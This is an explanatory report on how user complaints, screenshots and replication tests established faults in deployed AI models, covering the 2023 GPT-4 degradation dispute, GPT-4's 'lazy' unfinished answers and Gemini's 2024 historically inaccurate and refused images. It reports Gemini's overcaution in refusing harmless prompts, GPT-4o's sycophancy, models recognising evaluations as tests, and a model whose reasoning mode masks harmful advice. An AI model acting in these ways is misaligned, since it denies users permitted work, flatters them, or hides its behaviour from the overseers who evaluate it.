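# How user reports established that deployed AI models had misbehaved: the main public episodes, 2023–2026

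## What a user report can and cannot show

A user report is any complaint, screenshot, transcript or log that someone outside an AI company uses to claim that one of its models behaved wrongly. A model misbehaves when it departs from what its developer has published or said it intends, whether in the values its answers express, their accuracy or the quality of its work. An acknowledgement is a company's public statement that the reported behaviour was real and unwanted. Since 2023, user reports have led to several acknowledgements about models in public use. Google acknowledged that its Gemini assistant drew historically inaccurate images in February 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, was sycophantic.

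What users could prove depended on how companies build these products and how little of that process outsiders can see. No formal standard set how much evidence users had to provide.

### The layers behind an answer

Several separate components produce the text that a user gets from ChatGPT or Claude, and the developer can change any of them at any time without telling anyone.

A model's weights are the many billions of numbers that it learns in training and that make up the model itself. Most of its knowledge comes from a long first phase of training on text. A later phase, post-training, shapes its manner and values, often by rewarding preferred answers. The reward signal is the score that makes some kinds of answer more likely, and a modest change to it can shift the tone of everything the model writes.

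Besides the weights, a model's behavior depends on the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message and that the user usually never sees. One new line there can change the model's behavior within minutes, without any change to the weights. Product settings also affect behavior, including which version of the model handles a request, how long it works before replying, and what it retains from earlier chats. The serving layer is the hardware and software that run the model and deliver its answers, and a bug there can make a good model produce bad text.

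These changes all look the same to a user. If answers get shorter and sloppier, the cause might be new weights, an edited system prompt, a more restrictive setting, a misconfigured server or an A/B test, in which the developer gives some users a new version and others the old one and compares their reactions. During such a test, two users who disagree about whether the model has changed may both be right, because they may be using different versions.

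Developers complain that user reports rarely tell them which system to examine. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers said that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

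### Four questions in every complaint

A complaint about a model raises four questions: whether the output occurred, whether it is frequent or part of a systematic pattern, whether it departs from what the developer intends, and what caused it. Much of the public disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

Whether an output occurred, how often it occurs and whether the developer intended it are questions that require different evidence. A complete transcript can settle the first. The second requires the number of faulty answers and the total number of answers of that kind. The third requires something from the developer to compare the behaviour with, such as a published guideline or a promise made at launch. This comparison can be hard to settle. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as something that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy", and people can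 argue about an implicit policy for a long time.

Users can guess why a model misbehaved, and some guess well, but the developer has the records of what changed and when. The developer may not need to know the cause at first. It can restore the previous version (a rollback), then work out what went wrong and publish an account of it (a postmortem).

For some complaints, it does not matter how often the fault occurs. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, distinguish "instance-based" from "comparison-based" complaints. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", the complaint was instance-based, because users held that this should never happen. The researcher Latanya Sweeney's complaint was comparison-based. She searched for her own name and got advertisements about arrest records, but one such advertisement proved little. To show discrimination,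 she had to search for many names and compare the results statistically. Many complaints about chatbots are also comparison-based, although the people making them often argue as if one instance were enough.

### What a screenshot leaves out

The evidence in a user report is usually a screenshot, which is weak evidence for several reasons. The first is chance. A chatbot builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token a probability, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness. tianpan.co's *The Non-Determinism Tax* (2026) describes a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature zero on the model Qwen3-235B, gave 80 distinct answers. The runs were identical until the 103rd token, where 992 continued with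 "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

A model can answer the same prompt differently because of how servers process requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues trace the variation to this rounding combined with the way servers group requests. The size of the group changes the order of the additions, so other people using the service at the same time can affect the answer. A sceptic who tries the prompt once and gets a sensible reply has therefore not refuted the screenshot, which is itself too little evidence that the model regularly misbehaves.

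Selection is a more serious problem, because a person who gets forty dull answers and one appalling one will post the appalling one. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the faults that surface on social media are those that affect nearly everyone and make for funny or infuriating posts. Some of the posts they looked at came from people who were provoking the model for fun. Even a serious fault may never get wide attention if it spoils answers for only a few thousand people in an unglamorous line of work.

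The number of posts about an incident can also overstate the number of people who witnessed it. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, three accounts on X accused Meta's chatbot of censoring the event. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) shows that all three had posted the same screenshot, so their posts documented at most one conversation.

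The image may also leave out context that explains the model's reply. The user may have asked the model to play a villain in an earlier message, or set it to be rude in their saved preferences. Missing context can also make an honest user's report hard to confirm. A developer's tester who types the same words into a blank account may see nothing wrong if the fault depended on three months of chat history. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from the way people interact with personalised assistants.

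Finally, the screenshot may be fake. Faking one takes no skill. Know Your Meme's *How to Make Fake Screenshots Using Browser Dev Tools* explains how to rewrite the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it. In June 2024, a post on X appeared to expose a Russian troll account that had publicly displayed an error message because its credits for using GPT-4o had run out. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) explains that the company identified the forgery because the supposed computer code was invalid and got the model's name wrong. The original post drew five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times further.

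OpenAI could also examine the account behind the hoax, which had used its models for other posts. Outsiders have no such access, but they can repeat the reported input and see whether the same fault recurs, which addresses both forgery and cropping.

### Fifty screenshots and twenty strangers

At any large service, even a rare fault can produce many user reports. Suppose an assistant gives 5 billion answers a week and a fault appears in one out of every 10 million. That makes 500 faulty answers a week. If one in ten affected users posts a screenshot, 50 new ones appear each week, all genuine and from different people. Someone who sees them might conclude that the product is broken, even though 99.99999% of its answers are free of the fault.

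The volume is, if anything, modest. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary published by the United Nations University, gives the figure in its title for mid-2025, or over 17.5 billion messages a week.

Before release, a developer runs evaluations, which are fixed sets of tests that measure a model's behaviour or ability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that these sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If the test questions resemble ordinary use, an evaluation of 1,000 questions has about one chance in 10,000 of triggering the invented fault. The developer can therefore truthfully report that its tests found nothing, even when users have fifty genuine screenshots of the fault.

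Developers have started to narrow this gap. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) concede that most evaluations provide limited evidence about how often a behaviour will occur in use, partly because models can generally recognise them as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the company's alternative, which previews how a new model behaves in realistic conversations. According to algeriatech.news, the typical estimate is off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be estimated at between 7 and 15. The method cannot reliably detect anything rarer than one message in 200,000, and the invented fault is fifty times rarer than that.

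Suppose instead that one user posts the exact prompt, twenty strangers enter it in fresh chats, and eighteen of them get the fault. These twenty attempts are much better evidence of frequency than the fifty screenshots. If the prompt triggered the fault only half the time, eighteen or more hits would turn up in about one of every 5,000 sets of twenty attempts. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 68% to 99%. These figures depend on everyone who tried the prompt reporting back. If 200 people ran it and only those with something to show replied, the eighteen hits are much weaker evidence.

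The strangers have measured what Jones and colleagues call an elicitation probability, the chance that one particular query produces the behaviour, but not how often anyone sends that query. If one message in 9 million asks the question and the model fails on it nine times in ten, the overall failure rate is one in 10 million, the same as in the case of the fifty screenshots. A company that calls the fault vanishingly rare and a user who calls it almost certain may therefore both be right. Which number should count depends on how the fault affects the person who encounters it.

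### Everyday algorithm auditing

Ordinary users were testing automated systems in this way well before chatbots. Researchers usually reserve the word "audit" for something methodical. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites a definition that involves querying an algorithm repeatedly and drawing conclusions from its output. Shen and colleagues proposed the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the looser version, in which people detect, understand and interrogate problematic machine behaviour during normal use. They examined 15 cases, four of them closely, and identified four stages: someone notices a problem, others hear of it, people form and test hypotheses, and, with luck, a remedy follows. Many audits stop early or return to an earlier stage.

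One example is Twitter's tool for cropping pictures, which the company said it had tested for bias. In September 2020 a white user posted a wide image of himself and a Black colleague, and the preview showed only him. He swapped the two sides of the image and got the same result. Other users then ran their own tests. One placed the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he occupied. To check whether McConnell's red tie explained the result, the tester swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control. The users had never seen the code, but anyone could repeat the test by posting a picture, and everyone could see the result.

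However, good evidence did not guarantee attention. Booking.com users showed that giving a hotel the lowest mark in every category produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. Their finding got little publicity, though the company eventually changed the system. Business owners never proved their accusation that Yelp hid good reviews of firms that refused to advertise, but their campaign led to nearly 700 lawsuits.

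More recent research tries to structure users' efforts. In *WeAudit* (2025), Deng, Wang and colleagues had 45 students look for harmful output from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The students filed 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were visibly better made. A separate group of 84 people then checked the reports, and on average about 80% of them could see why the reporter objected. The rest mostly blamed vague writing. In a few cases, though, the researchers understood a harm that most checkers did not, which shows that a majority vote can miss a real fault. The researchers suspected that the reporters in these cases belonged to groups with few members among the checkers.

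Differences in who reports also limit what a large set of reports can show. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical test for whether a system harms one group more than others. It compares the group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If the share of reports is at least β times the share of users, and the group files at most b times as many reports per actual harm as the average, then its true risk is at least β/b times the average. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. But b cannot be determined from the reports alone, so a group that reports more readily can look the same as one that is harmed more often.

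The people who receive reports want to know much the same things as a sceptical bystander. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) gave 71 people AI help in finding failures in a shopping assistant, which raised their success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%. Four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted more than a list of failures. They asked what the testers had covered and whether a failure would recur after a fix. Even when a finding is reproducible, people need to know where to report it, and Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers did not know which reporting channels existed. This partly explains why so much of the evidence ends up on social media.

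### Three standards borrowed from law

Three legal standards for the strength of evidence are useful for comparison. Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that point to wrongdoing, not just a hunch. In American law, it allows a police officer to stop someone briefly and ask questions, but it does not prove wrongdoing. Most civil cases are decided on the balance of probabilities, which American courts call the preponderance of the evidence, and in which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means the evidence must leave no reasonable alternative explanation. Judges generally decline to express this standard as a percentage.

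The law requires more proof where a mistake would do more harm. By that logic, a company should need less evidence to investigate a model, or to pause a feature for a week, than to announce what went wrong. The standards also apply to each of the four questions separately. In the invented example, fifty unconnected screenshots a week prove beyond reasonable doubt that the fault occurs, but support only a reasonable suspicion that it is common. The twenty strangers prove beyond reasonable doubt that one prompt triggers it. Neither group's evidence supports more than a suspicion about the cause.

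## The dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse, 2023–2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by June some of its heaviest users were complaining that it had got worse. On 14 June one of them described "a steady degradation of the responses from GPT-4", in a post that Futurism later quoted. Others called the model "lazier" and "dumber", according to Business Insider, and The Hindu reported complaints that it had become evasive. A rumour also spread that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the model to save money.

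Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, wrote on Twitter on 13 July, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber," and said that each new version was smarter than the one before. His working hypothesis was that people notice faults they had missed when they use a model more heavily. He also asked for examples of decline. The Decoder reported that he blamed a bug for one example, in which GPT-4 got the answer right only on the second attempt.

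Under Welinder's hypothesis, a model can seem to get worse because people use it more. If an unchanging model fails on one request in a hundred, someone who sends it five requests a day will see a failure about every twenty days. If they start sending fifty a day, they will see one about every two days, and it will feel as if something has broken. But this explanation fits every wave of complaints equally well, including the later ones about Claude that Anthropic confirmed. Testing it required putting the same questions to the old model and the new one.

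OpenAI did change GPT-4 that summer. Its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced a new version on 13 June and said that software calling the model simply as "gpt-4" would move to it on 27 June. This applied to the API, the interface through which developers connect their own programs to the model, and developers could "pin" the March version to keep using it. OpenAI adjusted the model in ChatGPT separately and regularly. A complaint dated 14 June could not have been about the API switch, which had not yet happened.

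### The same questions in March and June

Within a week of Welinder's denial, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which put identical questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of the cheaper GPT-3.5. They used the API, where both versions were still available, so the study measured the difference between two releases that OpenAI had announced. It could not show whether either release had changed after it came out, or what ChatGPT's subscribers had been getting.

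The original study had four tasks. For mathematics, the researchers asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told the model to reason step by step. For programming, they used 50 recent problems from the "easy" section of LeetCode, a practice site that checks solutions automatically. They also asked 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and set 467 visual puzzles. The puzzle scores rose by about two percentage points for both models, but the other results moved a great deal:

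| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers identified correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Code that LeetCode accepted as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code accepted after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

The fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4% made the study famous. GPT-4's average reply to the prime-number questions also shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version skipped the reasoning and answered only "No".

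The third row of the table, which comes from a later version of the study, reverses the conclusion suggested by the second. The prompt had asked for "the code only", but in June GPT-4 put a row of quotation marks before and after its program. Chat windows use these marks to format code, but LeetCode's checker rejects them. Once the researchers removed them, GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 problems, compared with 26 in March. Its programming had improved, although any software that ran its output directly would have stopped working.

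Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the change was due to chance. They gave GPT-3.5 a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, and 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs, so randomness could account for only a fraction of the shift.

Another result helps explain why users disagreed so sharply. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A user whose regular questions were among those it newly got wrong would have seen a much larger decline than the average.

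### Lost ability or changed habits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought that most readers had misunderstood the study. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they distinguished between a model's capability (what it can do) and its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). An update normally repeats only the later phase of training, called post-training, which can bring out or suppress capabilities the model gained in the first phase. Behaviour should therefore vary from month to month while capabilities stay much the same.

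The prime-number test was their best example. All 500 numbers in it were prime, so a model that knew nothing about primes would have scored 100% by always saying yes and zero by always saying no. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime), which the original test had left out. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, while GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. This suggests that GPT-4 had never been good at the task and that its usual answer had changed from yes to no.

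The long answers from March had made the guess look like the result of a calculation. In one of them, GPT-4 listed every possible factor of 19,997 from 3 to 139 and concluded that the number was prime because none of them divided it, but it had not carried out any of the divisions.

This explains only part of the result. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and on the mixed set GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June score is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer, whether "prime" or "composite", but the March version must have been telling some of the numbers apart. The two groups' findings probably differ because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in the range, more than half of which are even.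 The March version seems to have distinguished the easy composites from primes, while the June version, answering without any reasoning, did not. That is still a change in behaviour rather than ability, since a different prompt might have brought the reasoning back.

The distinction matters to anyone accusing OpenAI of swapping in a weaker model, because that accusation requires evidence of lost capability. The study provided none, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not alleging deliberate degradation. The distinction matters less to a developer whose program has stopped working, who has a good complaint either way. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that such users get little comfort from hearing that the model still has the ability. In a summary of the dispute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) described the problem as a need for "slightly different prompts".

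The strongest evidence of a real regression came from a test of whether GPT-4 followed instructions. Chen and colleagues asked it to answer questions about 200 research abstracts with a yes or no inside square brackets. The March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5% of the time. The June version had used the brackets but capitalised the first letter. A program searching for "[yes]" would therefore find no match, though a human reader would barely notice the difference.

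OpenAI responded on 20 July by adding a note to its June announcement. It said that most of its metrics had improved, but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse" and that its evaluation methods were not perfect. It promised that pinned versions would not change, and it extended the March version's availability from September 2023 to at least June 2024. The note was much more cautious than Welinder's tweet of a week earlier, but OpenAI did not acknowledge any particular fault.

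In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) suspected that the novelty had worn off and people were seeing flaws that had always been there. He was more bothered by the lack of proper release notes, which would have made much of the argument unnecessary, and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

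### The lazy winter

Users began complaining again in November 2023, this time more specifically that GPT-4 was leaving jobs unfinished. In a post that Digital Trends reproduced, the writer Rohit Krishnan described asking for a table and getting only the first three lines, and asking the model to convert a file and getting the reply that it was too long. Such complaints are easier to check than a general sense of decline, because anyone can see whether a table is complete.

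OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X on 8 December. It said that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", that it had not updated the model since 11 November, and that "this certainly isn't intentional". It added that it was looking into a fix.

Many readers took this to mean that the model had grown lazy without anyone changing it, and one asked OpenAI how that was possible. In a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI clarified that the model had not changed itself. It said that differences between versions can be subtle, and that customers and staff may take a long time to notice a problem that affects only some prompts. On this account, the 11 November update could have caused the problem even though the complaints came weeks later. In a further statement, reported by CIO Dive, OpenAI said that training chat models was "not a clean industrial process".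 The company did not say whether anything besides the model, such as ChatGPT's system prompt, had changed since 11 November.

One proposed explanation was the "winter break hypothesis". A user replying to OpenAI's post wondered whether a model that imitates people, and is given the date, might be less useful in winter because most people are. ChatGPT's system prompt did include the date, so the idea was odd but testable.

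Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, used the API to test whether the date affected the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers. He gave the model, then the newest version of GPT-4, the same programming task repeatedly, with a system prompt that put the date in May for half the runs and in December for the other half. According to figures preserved by Willison, the average length across 477 answers for each month was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. By a t-test, the standard test for comparing two averages, the probability of so large a gap was less than one in four million if the date made no difference.

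Other people had trouble reproducing the result. Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers do not follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes, as DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reported. That objection carries limited weight with 477 answers for each month, because averages of large samples come close to a bell curve even when the individual values do not. The failed replications are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the gap between the months, going by Lynch's own numbers, was only about a third of a standard deviation. A repeat with 50 answers per month would miss an effect of that size more often than not, and a reliable repeat would need around 140 per month.

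A more basic weakness in Lynch's design was that he compared only one pair of dates on one task, when almost any edit to a system prompt can change the answers slightly. Without a comparison between other months, such as May and June, nobody could tell whether December was special. Even if it was, an answer 5% shorter is a much smaller change than a table that stops after three lines. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* fairly called the hypothesis "not proven".

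On 25 January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) introduced a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo that completed tasks such as writing code more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". In early February, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*, 2024). Together with the December post, these statements amount to an acknowledgement of the problem. But the January announcement gave no cause, rate or before-and-after figures, so outsiders could not tell how common the fault had been or whether the new version had fixed it.

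### Testing whether a model has changed

An outsider could in principle have checked OpenAI's statement that the model had not changed since 11 November. To do this, a tester sends a fixed set of prompts, saves many answers to each, repeats this later, and checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. Because even an unchanged model's answers vary, the tester has to compare how often each kind of answer appears.

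Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal procedure. They score the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by lining them up and counting the positions where the characters match. Let A be the average similarity between two answers from the first date, B the average between two from the second date, and C the average between one from each. The distance between the two collections is

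A + B − 2C

The distance is near zero if the model has not changed, because answers from different dates then resemble one another as much as answers from the same date. A change in the model lowers C and increases the distance.

Chance alone will produce some distance between the two sets of answers, so the tester needs a threshold. One way to set it is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, calculate the distance between the groups, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the model has changed. This method gives a false positive one time in twenty when the model hasn't changed, so if a thousand users each tested an unchanged model, about fifty would conclude that it had changed. Those fifty would also be the most likely to post about their results.

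In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantization, in which a company stores the weights with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run. Gao and colleagues then tested services that run Meta's Llama models for paying customers. Because Meta publishes the models' weights, the researchers could compare each service's answers with those of the original. Of 31 services tested in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from Meta's version. All four of Perplexity's services failed, while all those from Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

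A failed test shows that a service is different, but not whether it is worse. On programming problems, the statistical distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Users in 2023 would also have struggled to run such a test, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's weights. The only available reference was the model's earlier answers, and few people save hundreds of answers to identical prompts before they suspect a problem.

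### Cheaper and stricter tests

Since then, researchers have made it cheap enough to monitor models constantly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and ask for one token in return, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but their averages are stable, and in laboratory trials the averages shifted detectably after a single step of further training. Checking a model every hour costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

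The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, almost all in models with published weights. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. They detected no changes in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored, which fits the company's 2023 promise about pinned versions. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, reveal the probabilities the method needs. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from a new server.

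Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes without using the probabilities. They look for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. With the temperature at zero, an unchanged model keeps alternating between the two words, while even a tiny alteration usually breaks the tie and leaves only one of them. An unchanged model with an even tie will still give the same word in all three of three draws a quarter of the time, so the researchers used up to five prompts per service and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found changes in 8 of 53 services. In one case the provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced the model with an entirely different one.

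More sensitive tests also pick up more harmless differences, because honest companies run the same model on different hardware and with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) first measures how much legitimate versions of a service vary, then flags only differences beyond that range. In its trial, it kept false alarms within its target on all 26 honest services and needed only a few hundred requests to detect that a provider had diverted 10% of traffic to another model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the sample.

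Many complaints are about changes in a model's manner or values, which none of these methods measures. Testing for such changes requires scoring the content of the answers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two rounds of long test conversations with ChatGPT-5, from August and October 2025, both under the same API name. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones, and in October the ratio had reversed. Different teams ran the two rounds, but GPT-4o scored about the same in both, which suggests that the change of teams did not cause the gap.

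Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that studies of this kind, including the 2023 one, leave out a basic figure, the smallest change they could have detected. He proposes that testers first compare a model with itself, where the difference should be zero, and that anyone who reports "no change" should say how large a change the test could have missed.

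Kaplan also found that an ordinary product setting can completely hide a change in a model. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers to his test questions looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice had been harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Two users with different settings could therefore run the same careful test on the same weights and reach opposite conclusions.

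## Gemini's historically inaccurate images, February 2024

The complaints about Google's Gemini in February 2024 were much easier to judge than the claims that GPT-4 had changed. Researchers needed hundreds of prompts to test GPT-4, and they still disagreed about what the results meant. With Gemini, a user could type one line, get a picture of a Black man as a German soldier of 1943, and post it, and anyone who saw it could tell without statistics that something was wrong. Google acknowledged the fault within two days of the first viral post and stopped Gemini from generating images of people the next morning.

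### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024 (*Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*, 2024). In its main launch post, *Bard's latest updates*, the company promised "custom, wide-ranging visuals" generated by the Imagen 2 model. It described filters against violent and sexual images and against pictures of named people, but made no promise about historical accuracy. A week later, Google relaunched the chatbot as Gemini.

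The first complaints drew little attention. Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* (2024) traces the story to 9 February, when a Reddit user asked Gemini for a photo of a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman and got a woman who was not white. The user gave the same prompt to OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, which produced a white woman. The user posted both results, and the post collected about 660 upvotes over 12 days.

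The complaints reached X late on 19 February, when Debarghya Das, a former Google engineer, wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. He attached its pictures of Australian, American, British and German women, most of whom were women of colour, and the post reached 4.1 million views. The next day, Frank Fleming posted Gemini's answer to "Create an image of a pope" and challenged others to get it to produce a white man, which he had not managed to do. His post reached 18 million views. Also on 20 February, a user called John L posted four pictures of "a 1943 German soldier". One was white, one was Black and two were women of colour, according to AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024). Other users posted pictures of a couple in Germany in 1820, a 17th-century physicist and soldiers from Oliver Cromwell's army.

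On 21 February, Google said on X that it was aware of "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and was working to fix them immediately. It added that generating a wide range of people was generally good but was "missing the mark here", as Robertson reported in *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. On the morning of 22 February, Google paused all generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the causes the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

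Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on 27 February about the images and some of Gemini's written answers. He said that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more robust evaluations. Albergotti (2024) published the memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*.

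At that point, Gemini's ability to generate images of people was due back within weeks, according to The Decoder's *Google boss Pichai calls history-distorting AI images "completely unacceptable"*, but its return took six months. On 28 August (SiliconANGLE, 2024), Google announced in *New in Gemini* that Gemini would start generating images of people again with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. The company cited improved evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but gave no results from either.

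### Why the images were hard to dispute

Readers could check Gemini's images of soldiers and popes against the historical record, whereas to judge a screenshot of a lazy GPT-4 answer they had to know what the older version would have written. Google had not published a rule that pictures of the past must be accurate, but nobody at the company argued that it wanted these images. On 23 February, Raghavan put the implicit standard in writing when he said that people who ask for a particular cultural or historical setting should "absolutely" get an accurate response.

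The prompts were also short and needed no earlier conversation, so anyone could repeat them. Robertson and other reporters at The Verge tried some on 21 February. Gemini refused to draw German soldiers for Robertson on a desktop computer, but a colleague using the mobile app got them, with the same fault. A request for "a US senator from the 1800s" produced what looked like Black and Native American women, although no woman sat in the Senate until 1922. "The Founding Fathers", one of the most notorious prompts, produced almost only white men for Robertson. This result does not discredit the earlier screenshots, because outputs vary by chance and Google was already trying to fix the problem, which can quickly make a fault impossible for outsiders to reproduce.

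Some of the other complaints were weaker evidence than the images of soldiers. Many American women are women of colour, so only the proportion across many pictures of "an American woman" could show a fault. Refusals were also ambiguous, because Gemini refused many kinds of request, so users changed one word at a time. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* describes a request for a "glamour shot" of a couple that worked when the couple was Chinese, Jewish or South African and failed when it was white. Users had tested Twitter's cropping tool the same way in 2020, by swapping the politicians' ties.

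Most of the people spreading the examples were on the political right, as Robertson noted. Some alleged a conspiracy against white people, and at least one used a coded antisemitic reference. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes a rival chatbot, posted a cartoon that put xAI on the path of "Maximum truth-seeking" and Google and OpenAI on the path of the "Woke Racist", according to Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024). House Republicans shared a newspaper cover about the images with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. But one person who posted the German soldiers defended showing diversity "in certain cases" and objected only to Gemini's clumsiness.

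These motives probably affected which prompts people tried, which results they posted and what they said the results meant, but they could not affect what Gemini drew when a reporter at The Verge typed the prompt. Google also had the records and a strong incentive to expose a forgery, as OpenAI did with the fake Russian troll account a few months later, but it confirmed the fault.

### Google's two causes

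Raghavan attributed the trouble to two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

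The first cause explains the soldiers and popes well, but the second, excessive caution, explains the refusals less well. A model that had grown too cautious should have refused Chinese couples about as often as white ones, but in the paired prompts Gemini refused only the white ones. Raghavan wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to depict any group, but he did not explain why it had refused this one, or what had made the model more cautious "over time" when the feature was three weeks old. Safety training may have taught the model to associate requests for white people with racist uses, but that is a guess.

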